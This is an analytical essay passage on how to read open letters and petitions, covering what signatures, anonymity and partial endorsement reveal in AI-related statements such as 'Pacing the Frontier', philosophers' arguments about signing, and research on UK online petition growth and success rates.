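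Battaglini and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants played citizens with private information and others played policymakers. When the two groups' interests conflicted strongly, the citizens' protests were less informative and the policymakers paid less attention to them. The citizens' choices were still more informative than the theory predicted, perhaps because few people work out what their signature would mean if it were decisive.

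When citizens could share information in groups before deciding, their protests became more informative in both settings. Policymakers gave them more attention, at least when there were few citizens, and made better-informed decisions in the Mechanical Turk experiment. Pooling evidence gives a group more to base its decisions on than any member has alone, so AI researchers who discuss test results with colleagues may be better informed when they decide whether to sign a letter.

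Someone who signs a letter only because a colleague did adds no evidence for its claims. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous. Experts who have tested it have a 60% chance of signing a warning if it is dangerous and a 30% chance if it is safe. If ten experts tested it independently and all ten signed, the reader's belief that it is dangerous should rise above 99%. If one expert tested it and the other nine signed because that expert had, the reader's belief should rise only to 33%, the same as for a single signature.

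The reader also needs to know how many people the organiser asked. If thirty experts tested the system, the reader should expect about nine signatures if it is safe and eighteen if it is dangerous. The same ten names are then evidence that the system is safe, and the reader's belief that it is dangerous should fall from 20% to less than 0.5%. Organisers publish the names they collect, but they rarely say how many people declined.

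### What the employees' list shows

*Pacing the Frontier* is unusual because outsiders could at least estimate how many employees were eligible to sign it. Mowshowitz reports Andrew Trask's estimates, which ranged from 9.8% of staff at Anthropic to 1.9% at Google.

The figure for Google is the least reliable. Trask divided the company's signatures by what Mowshowitz takes to be the headcount of Google DeepMind. But some signatories who gave Google as their employer work in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. The share of all Google employees who signed must therefore be well below 1.9%, and the share at Google DeepMind is uncertain.

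These percentages are a lower bound on support for the statement, because some supporters never heard of it and others avoid signing anything in public. If 30% of employees at both Anthropic and Google support the request and only supporters sign, then after 9.8% of Anthropic's staff have signed, 22% of those who haven't are supporters. At Google, using Trask's 1.9%, the figure is 29%. Learning that a particular Google employee did not sign would therefore barely change a reader's estimate of whether that person supports the request.

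Lohmann (1995), in *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, treats abstention as information for policymakers, which it can be if most supporters would have signed. But people may also decline to sign because they disagree with a letter's demand, even though they accept its view of the world. Andrew McAfee, for example, did not sign the economists' statement, but the version he wrote for his Geekway blog replaces its cautious "may" with "is likely to", so a reader would have been wrong to take his absence for scepticism about AI.

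In a copy of the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, from 28 July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 entries (24%) show only "Anonymous" and an employer. By a rough count, about 35% of signatories at Google were anonymous, compared with 24% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. This may be because signing felt riskier at Google, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement. The difference could also have other causes, such as a greater habit of public argument at the other two companies.

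Someone who signs anonymously risks less, so their signature is weaker evidence of how strongly they feel. They also can't use it to impress colleagues or appear beside famous people, so some of the less relevant reasons for signing are less likely. Readers have to trust the organisers that an anonymous signatory exists and works where the list says. Organisers can also choose which name to display. Roon, a well-known pseudonymous OpenAI employee, told followers that he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

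Signatories' job titles also matter. Many signatories build advanced AI, including the chief scientists of several companies and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models. Journalists may describe the whole group this way, but the list also includes recruiters, account executives and a content producer. These people may have thoughtful opinions about AI policy but have less first-hand evidence of how soon AI will automate research.

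The 70 comments in that copy are the best evidence of what signatories share. Luke Bennett of Anthropic thinks there is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". His colleague Jeremy Hadfield does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that careless attempts to control the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than improvise in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI fears both governments and companies that use regulation against competitors, and calls his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement".

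These people disagree about whether anyone should slow down, who should decide and whether governments deserve trust. Nearly all of them could agree that a way to slow AI down if necessary would be useful, which is close to what the statement asks for. Few signatories left a comment, and those who did probably feel more strongly than the others, so the comments show the range of opinions better than how common each one is.

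### Surprising names and false names

News coverage often singles out unexpected signatories. One such signatory of the economists' statement was Daron Acemoglu, whom Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes as a "noted AI productivity skeptic". A sceptic's signature can change a reader's opinion more than an enthusiast's because the reader had less reason to expect it.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that an enthusiast accepts a claim and a 5% chance that a sceptic does. Anyone who accepts the claim has a 40% chance of signing, and anyone else has a 2% chance. The enthusiast's signature raises the reader's estimate from 80% to 99%, and the sceptic's from 5% to 51%. The sceptic's signature changes the reader's estimate more, but the reader should still be much less sure that the sceptic accepts the claim.

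This depends on the sceptic having no other reason to sign. If a sceptic who rejects the claim would sign with probability 0.2, perhaps because another part of the letter appeals to them, the signature raises the reader's belief only from 5% to about 10%. Acemoglu had another reason to sign, because he wanted developers to redirect AI towards helping workers. His signature is good evidence that he wants this, but poor evidence that he now accepts other economists' productivity forecasts.

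Acemoglu's scepticism about productivity also did not mean he thought AI was harmless; he told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within the next decade. Fortune (2026) described his signature as less surprising than it might have been, because Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped organise the statement, has a reputation for getting people who disagree to work together. Readers should conclude less from an unlikely name when the organiser is more persuasive.

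Some of the people listed may not have signed, as happened with the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute later said that all the names at the top of that list were genuine. A forger has more reason to add a celebrity than an unknown lecturer, so the most prominent names need the most checking.

Even rare forgeries can greatly weaken strong evidence. In the last row of the table of illustrative letters, only 1% of experts who rejected the claim signed. If pranksters added another 5% of these experts to the list, the reader's belief after seeing a name would fall from 93% to 68%.

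On another of its open letters, the Future of Life Institute marks a signature as verified if it has been in direct contact with the signatory or can link to a public declaration by them. This protects well against impostors, but it can't show whether a genuine signatory agrees with the text.

### Economists who sign along ideological lines

A long list of experts is less impressive if readers could have predicted most of the names from the experts' politics. David Hedengren, Daniel Klein and Carrie Milton investigated this in *Economist Petitions: Ideology Revealed* (2010). They collected several dozen petitions signed by economists and sorted them by whether the proposals would increase or reduce individual liberty, meaning freedom from government intervention. A higher minimum wage, for example, would reduce liberty in this sense.

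Economists who had signed petitions for less intervention on one subject seldom signed petitions for more on another, although trade, wages and taxes raise quite different economic questions. The authors concluded that petitions reveal a good deal about their signers' ideology.

The study's warning is useful, but its authors favour free markets themselves and decided which proposals counted as increasing liberty. Economists who never sign petitions may also be less ideological than those who do. And a consistent record need not be a sign of bias, since someone with good evidence that governments intervene badly in one market may reasonably doubt that they will do better in another.

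In Lohmann's terms, officials learn little from a petition that attracts only its usual supporters. They could learn more from *We Must Act Now*, whose signatories included economists as far apart as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. But their agreement on the text did not mean that economists agreed about AI. Platformer noted that a month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected a loss and three expected a gain.

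All 16 could have signed a statement that AI "could" displace many workers. Unlike a letter, a survey shows how many people hold each view, so even a small one is a better guide to what economists expect than a count of signatures.

### Common knowledge

Readers of a published list also learn what other people have read. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe explains that this matters because people often want to do something, such as join a protest or buy a new kind of computer, only if others will do it too. Each person has to expect the others to act, not just know that they are interested. He argues that public ceremonies and widely watched advertisements help by letting everyone in the audience see that everyone else is watching.

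Suppose two engineers each receive a private email saying that the other is worried about safety. Each now knows about the other's worry, but can't be sure that the other knows about theirs. Announcing both worries at a meeting they both attend would remove that doubt. A public list of signatures does much the same for people who have never met.

The economist Timur Kuran studied why such worries stay hidden. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he calls misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure "preference falsification". When many people do it, an unpopular policy or government can look secure until a small event encourages a few of them to speak, and their example encourages others. He used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

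Suppose ten engineers at one company are privately worried. One would speak up regardless, but the other nine would speak only if at least two people already had. So only one speaks, and an outsider would think the other nine were content. If the company's chief scientist then signs an open letter, two people have spoken and the other nine join them. That signature raises the number of people speaking from one to eleven without changing anybody's opinion.

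An outsider would see the same sequence if the nine engineers had no worries and just followed their chief scientist. Kuran's theory covers this too, because social pressure can make people exaggerate their support as easily as hide it. Once most respected people in a field have signed something, those who disagree may find it safer to sign or keep quiet, and the list may then give a false impression of agreement.

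John Schulman gave a limited reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He said it helps establish common knowledge about "the possible need for coordination mechanisms". This describes the text accurately, since the signatories ask for tools the world may need.

Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, writes in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various laboratories see that all the others "also think we need to slow this down". The list cannot yet show this, because the four companies with the most signatories are all American, and Hadfield, for one, signed without thinking that anyone needs to slow down now. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad to see "consensus across labs", but over 90% of employees at the three companies Trask counted had not signed.

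Partial endorsement matters less for making a subject safer to raise than for measuring opinion. A nervous engineer who wants to ask a manager about slowing down only needs the manager to know that the chief scientist has publicly treated the subject as reasonable, even if the chief scientist does not agree with every sentence of the letter. Anonymous signatures help less, because the engineer learns that sympathetic colleagues exist but not who they are.

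### Why a bland statement can be useful

In his essay on the economists' statement, Dave Karpf explains how a text can attract attention without saying much. He attributes the statement's force to the combination of an alarming title, "We Must Act Now", and the names of Nobel laureates, several of whom are sceptics. The New York Times headline, "Nearly 200 Economists and Tech Leaders Warn of A.I. Threats", sounds far more definite than anything in the text.

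Karpf calls the economists' statement "a request for research funding". He imagines a version for his own field to show how little the signatories had committed themselves to. Political scientists would declare, with practically all of them agreeing, that American elections might become more polarised and less competitive, that this could affect democracy, and that governments should therefore fund more political science and listen to political scientists.

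Sceptics could sign because the statement was bland, and their signatures made the list newsworthy. As in the earlier illustration, people who read the headline may assume that the signatories fully endorse a strong claim, when the text is evidence only of the minimum they agree on. Reading the whole statement can prevent this mistake, but many people will see only the headline.

Karpf is less convincing about the statement's purpose. He treats it as part of a communications campaign by the AI industry, which he thinks needs regular news to keep investors believing in rapid change. But four economists organised it, and wanting research funding is a different motive from wanting to support AI companies' share prices. The statement suited the industry, but this does not show that its organisers intended it to.

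Bland messages may also do some good. The economist Eric Rasmusen considered why people send politicians messages that seem to contain no argument, only a strong desire to change the politicians' minds. His explanation is that such a message can lead a politician to take an issue more seriously and look into it. Senders expect the politician to agree with them after studying the issue. If they thought the facts were against them, they would have less reason to draw attention to it.

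This suits *We Must Act Now* rather well, since its first demand is for more study, but would be less helpful to people who already know which law they want. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of the US Congress, argues that protests with a clear and focused message are more likely to affect policy than unfocused ones. Noah Smith, who declined to sign the economists' statement, likewise said he wanted to know "exactly what the actions are".

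## Why some people refuse letters they mostly agree with

A friend asked Noah Smith to sign *We Must Act Now*. Smith could see that the statement looked too bland to be worth refusing, but he wanted to know exactly what actions it meant, because he expected someone to announce them later. If the organisers published a second statement with specific policies, he thought people would link him to those policies even if he had signed only the first, since few would check. He did not want to give his "imprimatur to unknown policy proposals".

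### Signing for policies that come later

Adding a signature is easier than withdrawing one. Smith's title ends with "(Yet)", and he said he would consider signing if the organisers added specifics. He lost little by waiting, but the organisers lost more, because a name helps a letter most on the day journalists write about it. There would have been no letter if every economist they invited had waited to see the policies.

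People outside the campaign can also reuse a letter's language for a stronger demand. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development. In September 2026, a group of state lawmakers who had led work on AI safety laws wrote on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on the laboratories to agree on a way of doing so immediately. Later that month, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* used the letter's title as a label for calls by several chief executives for a slowdown. Someone who saw the phrase in September could easily have assumed that all the employees who signed the letter wanted a slowdown too.

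Signatories with an audience can correct such mistakes. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter had signed two letters defending the academic freedom of Nathan Cofnas, a philosopher whose writing on race had led to an investigation at Cambridge. When a third letter appeared in 2026, Leiter (2026) refused to sign it. He wrote to the Chronicle of Higher Education that it rested on "a total misunderstanding of academic freedom", and published his reply on his blog. Smith also has a widely read blog, so he could have done the same if a second statement had appeared. Smith's argument is stronger for an unknown economist, who would have no good way to tell readers "I signed only the first statement".

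DeLong, who republished Smith's essay, thought the objection was very fair. He compared the statement to the "politician's syllogism" from the comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this. In his experience, people who begin by asking for agreement that something must be done usually have a particular policy in mind, but don't think they can win support for it yet. Even so, he might have signed such a slight text himself.

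DeLong's two reactions are hard to reconcile. If organisers use vague statements to win support for policies they haven't revealed, a text with little in it should make him more suspicious. He did not know whose agenda this text might serve, and the organisers' comments suggest that they had no single policy in mind. His suspicion is a reason to ask them what they plan to do next, but it is weak evidence that they were hiding their plans.

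Smith had another reason to refuse, which more detail might not have removed. He thought it was a bad idea to "steer" AI towards helping workers because nobody can tell in advance which inventions will help them. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of the steam engine. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI, predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but demand for them rose. Smith also doubted that any panel of experts could steer AI well, and noted that employment among young Americans was about the same as before ChatGPT. He agreed that AI's security risks called for action, but thought that doing nothing might be the right economic policy.

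Andrew McAfee was closer to agreeing with the statement. In his geekway post, he objects mainly to what he calls upstream governance, which means building institutions to deal with a technology's effects before anyone knows what they are. He argues that the effects might be small, existing institutions might cope, or the new ones might do harm.

In his own version, McAfee predicts "major gains in living standards" before he mentions any risks, and he replaces steering with the ability to respond quickly. Readers who compare the two texts can see that he expects rapid change, wants more research and rejects one particular approach to regulation, which is much more than they could have learned from his signature.

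But a text written to suit one person may not suit anyone else. Two readers who commented on the post objected to the change that mattered most to McAfee. One preferred the original because Congress had done nothing about social media's harm to children in more than a decade. The other doubted that institutions could legislate fast enough to catch up with technology.

### Whether signatures are reasons

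Smith and McAfee might have signed a better statement, but Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thinks philosophers should not sign petitions at all, even when they agree with every word. She explained why in the New York Times in August 2019, after someone asked her to sign a petition against deplatforming philosophers for their views on sex and gender ("Why Philosophers Shouldn't Sign Petitions", title as given in Piippo 2019, *Philosophers Reason, and Reject Belief Imposition*).

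Why Evolution Is True's *Philosopher* (2019), a reply by the biologist Jerry Coyne, quotes Callard's argument at length. She begins by separating a petition into an argument and a list of names, which is meant to persuade readers by how many people agree and how respectable they are. But she argues that even if a claim is true, its popularity doesn't explain why it is true, which is what an inquisitive person wants to know.

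Callard does not think it helps if the signatories are experts. A reader can question one expert and learn from the answers, but a list of them is "about as conducive to conversation as a firing squad". As more people sign, readers feel more pressure to agree without getting a better explanation. She compares philosophers to doctors, who must not use unsound procedures, and considers persuasion by majority or authority an unsound way to inquire. Nobody would use a petition to settle whether knowledge is justified true belief, and she thinks the urgency of a question about real people is no excuse for treating it less philosophically.

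Callard objects to the names on a petition, not to its argument. Without the names, the organisers would still have an argument, and critics could answer it instead of organising a petition of their own. She accepts that philosophers may take part in politics, but asks them to stop using their collective standing as philosophers to persuade people.

Coyne, her colleague at Chicago, replied that most petitions do give reasons, so readers can judge the argument. He also thought that numbers matter when the signatories are experts. If a hundred ethicists reach the same conclusion, each has probably approached the question a little differently, and the conclusion is harder to dismiss as one person's eccentric opinion. But this holds only if they reached it independently, and signatories often don't.

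A law professor argued in The Faculty Lounge's *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* (2019) that non-experts who have to make decisions need to know whether experts agree, and that a letter from many climate scientists shows this better than the most careful article by one. The professor added that Callard's comparison with medicine was awkward, since medicine depends heavily on consensus. Both can be right, because Callard is describing how people should inquire, while the professor is thinking of officials who must act before they have time to understand the whole subject. An official may reasonably rely on a list of experts to make a decision, but the list won't improve their understanding of the problem.

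The philosopher Tom Whyman agreed with Callard more than the tone of his reply suggests. In The Outline's *We the undersigned would like philosophy to remain quite useless*, he accepts that a claim is no truer because many people endorse it. But he thinks their willingness to endorse it can still be relevant to someone looking into the question. On this view, a signature is a kind of testimony about what the signatory believes, which readers can consider alongside the arguments.

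Treating a signature as testimony seems the best answer to Callard, because people routinely rely on testimony when they cannot check something themselves. But it makes partial endorsement harder to defend. Testimony is useful only if accurate, and someone who signs a letter while rejecting its main demand gives readers inaccurate testimony about that demand.

In *Academics and Open Letters*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Keith Whittington (2020) distinguishes between signing as a citizen and signing as an academic. When he signs a petition as a citizen, he adds one more name, and the number of names is what counts. When a letter mentions his title and university, he is offering his expertise, so he thinks he should sign only if he has studied the subject and agrees with the whole text. If a letter has thirteen points, he has to be "willing to own all thirteen points". Organisers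 want readers to think that every signatory supports all the major claims, so he believes that signing with private reservations would mislead readers.

Other law professors have adopted similar rules. Whittington quotes Josh Blackman, who generally signs only what he has written himself. The law professor who wrote the Faculty Lounge post signs only letters in their own academic fields. Stephen Bainbridge avoids most group letters but signed one from corporate law academics about a Delaware bill, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *On Not Signing Most Open Group Letters by My Fellow Legal Academics* (2025). These rules are stricter than those most people seem to follow. Hardly any of the early pause-letter signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec quote could have signed under Whittington's rule.

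Whether signatories mislead anyone depends on what readers expect. Benjamin Rosman, who signed the pause letter, thought nobody agrees with everything in such a document. If all readers assumed the same, they would take a signature to mean only that the signatory supported the letter on balance.

Amia Srinivasan, a philosopher at Oxford, also defends signing imperfect letters. In *If We Say Yes* (2024), she says she understands why some colleagues refuse to sign any, especially those with insecure jobs or uncertain immigration status. But she thinks a general rule against signing can be "a convenient excuse" for people who hesitate to stand up for their principles. She had many objections to a letter against Cambridge's investigation of Cofnas, including that it did not condemn his racism or distinguish between supporting him and opposing the investigation. She signed anyway because she thought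 universities would use the same powers against people whose politics she shared.

Nate Soares took a similar view of the superintelligence statement. He would have worded it differently, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz, he wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". If everyone followed Whittington's rule, signatory lists would be more accurate but much shorter, and allies who disagreed over a few words would struggle to act together.

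### What readers think the signatories want

News coverage of *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that readers may not make the allowances Rosman expected. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, opens by saying that senior staff had urged the US government to slow AI development. The next sentence gives the actual request, which was to support developing tools to pace it. MediaPost made the same mistake in its headline, *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026).

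The Next Web's headline, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, described the request correctly without extra words, and the article explains that the signatories were not asking anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also wrote that they wanted help building tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary.

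The mistake matters to signatories like Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta. In her comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, she called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. She wanted to design the tools carefully before a crisis because a poor design could do more harm than good. Anyone who saw only CNN's headline would have thought she was calling for a slowdown.

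Critics also guessed at the signatories' motives. The Next Web quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who asked why company heads needed the government's help when they "could just stop". Other critics thought the large companies wanted rules that would keep competitors out. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, gives a simpler explanation in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He signed because he agreed with the statement, and he believes that everyone he knows who signed it was sincere, though he can't vouch for the others.

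Most of the pause letter signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not fear extinction, though readers of the letter could also easily assume that its signatories did.

Mowshowitz complains that critics attribute the demand for a pause even to people who never signed the letter, and use it "as a club" against them. He also thinks the letter weakened the later *Statement on AI Risk*. He gives no examples of such critics, and the accusation affects him personally, since he worries about AI but refused to sign the pause letter.

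McAfee's post, written more than three years after the pause letter, is a milder case. He uses the letter as a warning against *We Must Act Now*, which contains nothing about a pause. He wonders how many of the more than 2,000 initial signatories "now think that pause would have been a good idea", as if they had all thought so in 2023. Emad Mostaque, one of the signatories, had publicly doubted the pause within days of the letter.

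The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan described the superintelligence statement just as loosely. According to Mowshowitz, Krishnan called it a "Stop AI" letter, although it concerned only superintelligence and Krishnan did not expect even human-level AI soon.

Such misunderstandings can also harm signatories professionally. Srinivasan reports that the University of Cologne withdrew a visiting professorship from the philosopher Nancy Fraser because she had signed a letter about Palestine. The university said that its close ties to Israeli institutions were incompatible with the letter's call for an academic boycott. Srinivasan does not suggest that Fraser had doubts about the boycott, but a signatory who did could not have shown them on the list and could have lost the professorship just the same.

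### Regretting the other names

Some people regret signing a letter because of who else signed it. In July 2020, Harper's Magazine published "A Letter on Justice and Open Debate", in which writers and academics with a wide range of politics defended free expression. Outside the Beltway's *Reaction to Letter on Justice and Open Debate Proves its Point* quotes a report about one signatory, who asked to remain anonymous. She said she had not known who all the others were when she agreed to take part, and might not have signed if she had.

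According to the same post, another signatory, the historian Kerri Greenidge, asked for a retraction after discovering that people she disagreed with had also signed. The blogger found it funny that someone would withdraw her support for a letter on free expression for this reason.

On one view, the blogger is right. The letter's wording did not change when the names came out, so anyone who had agreed with it still had reason to agree. Yoshua Bengio defended signing the pause letter in much the same way.

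But names can change how readers understand a vague text. A general sentence in favour of open debate may seem uncontroversial on its own, but it can look like support for one side of a bitter dispute if readers associate some of the signatories with that side. The anonymous signatory's regret is reasonable if she cared how people would interpret her signature. Smith had a similar worry about *We Must Act Now*, but he expected a later statement to change the meaning, while she found that the other names had already changed it.

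Srinivasan knew some of the other names on the Cofnas letter before she signed it, so she could weigh the embarrassment of appearing beside some of them against the letter's purpose. Organisers could give the first people they approach the same chance by showing them a draft list and letting them withdraw before publication. Some would withdraw, and organisers who wanted politically opposed signatories would probably lose the most names.

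### Ways to record a reservation

Signatories who disagree with part of a letter can publish a comment with their signature, as some did on *Pacing the Frontier*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he did not know what form the tools should take, and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put AI in the hands of a few people. The organisers kept both names, but they had to publish doubts that opponents could quote and make it obvious that signatories disagreed about what to do next.

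A comment lets a signatory prove later what they thought, but it does much less to correct a headline, because readers may never see it. CNN's story quoted John Schulman, who supported the request, and The Next Web quoted Leo Gao, who wanted a slowdown. Neither story included Song's warning or Achiam's doubts.

Drafters can also put a disclaimer in the text itself. In the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which researchers drew up after a workshop in May 2023, the signatories say that they "do not all necessarily endorse every point". This is honest and saves everyone from writing a comment. But it doesn't identify who disagrees with what, so readers have reason to trust each signature a little less, including those of people who agree with everything.

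Some readers ignore disclaimers. In November 2023, Srinivasan signed a letter about Gaza that defended the freedom to discuss whether genocide was possible there, and noted that not all signatories thought Israel was committing genocide. The letter also condemned Hamas's attack and affirmed the need to protect Jewish life in Germany. She reports that an editor at the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, with this letter in mind, still declared that Jews had an "enemy" at universities.

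A separate statement gives its author full control over the wording. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter of July 2026 and, according to Willison, published its own position three days later. It said it had never called for a ban on open-weights models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which the letter's signatories wanted to protect. By not signing, Anthropic avoided endorsing a policy it opposed, but the letter lost the support of a leading AI company, whose absence Willison called notable.

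A separate statement works well for a company or a popular blogger, but few people would read one by an unknown engineer. People can also sign a letter and explain their views at length somewhere else. Srinivasan did this in her essay, and Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic used his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* to link to an essay about slowing AI development. The letter still gets the signature, and readers can find out what the signatory thinks, though most people who see the name will not look.

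None of the six AI statements let people sign only the parts they agreed with. In the earlier illustration, a letter demanding an immediate slowdown got 550 signatures, but only 200 of the signatories wanted one. If the organiser had let people sign each part separately, only those 200 names would have appeared beside the demand. Readers would have got accurate figures, but the campaign would have lost its most impressive headline.

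Letting people sign individual clauses would make a letter more like an opinion poll, though it would still leave out people who reject every clause. Molly Gardner suggested a poll in a comment on *Need for a petition or open letter?* (Leiter, 2017). Hundreds of people had signed an open letter criticising the philosopher Rebecca Tuvel, while only a few bloggers had publicly defended her. Gardner worried that journalists would conclude that most philosophers agreed with the letter, because there was no comparable number for the other side.

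A person can also ask for changes before signing, as Daron Acemoglu did with the economists' statement. If the organisers agree, they gain a signatory, who then has fewer reservations to record. But they are unlikely to rewrite the text for someone whose name adds little, and any change may put off other people. Once hundreds of people have signed, the organisers can't fairly change the text's meaning without asking them all again.

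Withdrawing is the last resort, and is probably the most harmful thing a single signatory can do to the letter. The total hardly changes, but journalists get a new story and readers may wonder who else has doubts. Withdrawing may not help the signatory much, either. By the time Greenidge asked for a retraction, people were already arguing about the list, and bloggers could make fun of her for changing her mind. A withdrawn name can also remain in copies of the list. Someone saved the names on *Pacing the Frontier* the day it came out, so anyone who withdrew later would still be in that copy.

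## What petition research finds about attention and policy change

Many signatories of the pause letter mainly wanted to draw attention to AI. That is a good reason to sign if attention eventually changes what officials do. For more than fifty years, political scientists have studied whether it does, using news coverage, official petitions and, more recently, scientists' letters about COVID-19.

### From news coverage to policy

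Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term agenda-setting in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential election, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. They also measured how much attention the news media serving those voters gave each issue. The correlation between media attention and the voters' answers was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

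The comparison covered only five broad issues, and it doesn't show whether the media influenced the voters or editors followed their audience's interests. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder tested the media's influence in experiments described in *News That Matters* (1987). They edited television news so that some people saw more stories about a particular problem, such as weak defences. Those viewers then generally rated that problem as more important.

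John Kingdon studied the step from attention to policy in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and that policy is most likely to change when all three come together. He called these brief opportunities policy windows.

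A letter that convinces a minister that a new technology is dangerous may still not change policy if nobody has a workable law ready, or if the governing party has just promised to cut regulation. An accident or a change of government two years later may make action possible, and officials will then probably turn to a proposal that already exists.

Kingdon also found that academics and other specialists had more influence over the proposals that officials considered than over which problems got attention. Presidents, their senior appointees and members of Congress did more to set the agenda. Experts who sign a letter that warns of a problem but proposes no policy are therefore trying to shape the agenda, where they usually have less influence.

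### How British online petitions grow

In another theory of agenda-setting, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that political attention to an issue barely changes for long periods and then jumps. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street*, tested whether support for petitions grows in the same way. They tracked daily signatures on 8,326 petitions on the prime minister's website from February 2009 to March 2011.

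The government had promised to answer any petition with 500 signatures, but only 534 petitions (6%) got that many. Of these, 230 did so on the day they opened, and only five took more than four months. As the theory predicts, most petitions hardly grew on most days, and a few had occasional days of enormous growth.

The number of signatures on the first day was a good predictor of the final total. Hale and colleagues' regression implies that 1,000 extra signatures on the first day were associated with a final total about 50% higher.

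In 2011, a new government website raised the threshold for a reply to 10,000 signatures and made petitions with 100,000 eligible for a parliamentary debate. *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013) uses data on 19,789 petitions from this site, collected hourly for 18 months. Half had only one signature, 0.7% reached 10,000 and 0.1% reached 100,000. Petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours.

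The researchers described this growth with a simple model:

N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1 + μ × r(t))

N(t) is the number of signatures after t hours. μ measures how strongly a particular petition appeals to people, and r(t) measures how easily petitions t hours old spread on the website as a whole.

For example, suppose r is 1 for the first ten hours and 0.001 after that. A petition with a μ of 0.5 grows by half every hour, from one signature to 58 in the first ten hours. A petition with a μ of 1 doubles every hour and reaches 1,024. Over the next ten hours, the second petition gains only about ten signatures and the first gains almost none. The real decline in r was more gradual, but r had still fallen to 0.001 after ten hours.

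About half the website's visitors came from Facebook or Twitter, where people soon stop seeing a post. This may explain why the researchers found no slow build-up to a tipping point, which they would have seen if most people had waited for others to sign. They concluded that a petition's fate is "virtually set" after 24 hours.

More recent evidence makes this look too strong. According to the Petitions Committee (2026), the group of MPs that oversees the current system, most petitions that reach 100,000 signatures do so in the second half of the six months they are open. A strong first day may still predict a high total, but the first-day figures don't show that an organiser can make an unpopular petition succeed by rushing to collect early signatures, since popular petitions would start fast anyway.

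Both studies found that petitions grew more slowly after reaching their official target. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) suggests that campaigners may then work less hard and potential signatories may think the petition has already succeeded.

### Three meanings of success

Researchers use "success" to mean that a petition reached a threshold, got a response or changed a decision. The success rate depends heavily on which meaning they choose.

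The thresholds of 10,000 and 100,000 signatures still applied in November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Find, sign and create petitions*. Most petitions are rejected before they can reach either. By 25 March 2026, the Petitions Committee's staff had checked 18,269 petitions in the current Parliament, rejected 13,739 and opened 4,530. Of the 3,758 petitions opened in 2025, 200 (5.3%) had reached 10,000 signatures by March 2026, and 43 of these had reached 100,000.

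As of 10 April 2026, UK Parliament's *Petitions* page showed 282 petitions with a government reply and 20 waiting for one. It listed 52 petitions as debated, 16 as waiting for a debate and one as not debated. The committee's count of debated petitions is higher, at 65, probably because it includes some from the previous Parliament.

The most detailed comparison of outcomes covers the 2015 to 2017 Parliament. Leston-Bandeira (2019), in *Parliamentary petitions and public engagement*, counted 31,731 submitted petitions, of which staff opened 10,950.

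| Meaning of success | Petitions | Share of those opened | Share of those submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 signatures | 487 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| A written government reply | 487 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 signatures | 66 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 signatures and a debate | 50 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Evidence of an effect on policy | At least 3 | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The government answered every petition with 10,000 signatures, but only about one in 3,650 open petitions demonstrably affected policy. This is probably an underestimate, because Leston-Bandeira mainly studied petitions with more than 100,000 signatures and could have missed others that had some influence.

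Reaching a signature threshold hasn't always guaranteed a reply. Wright (2016), in *'Success' and online political participation*, reports that about 300 petitions on the old Downing Street site, with over 750,000 signatures between them, never got the reply they were due. A reply can also be a refusal, as in April 2026, when the government answered the "Stop the Chagos Deal" petition by saying the deal was vital for Britain's defence.

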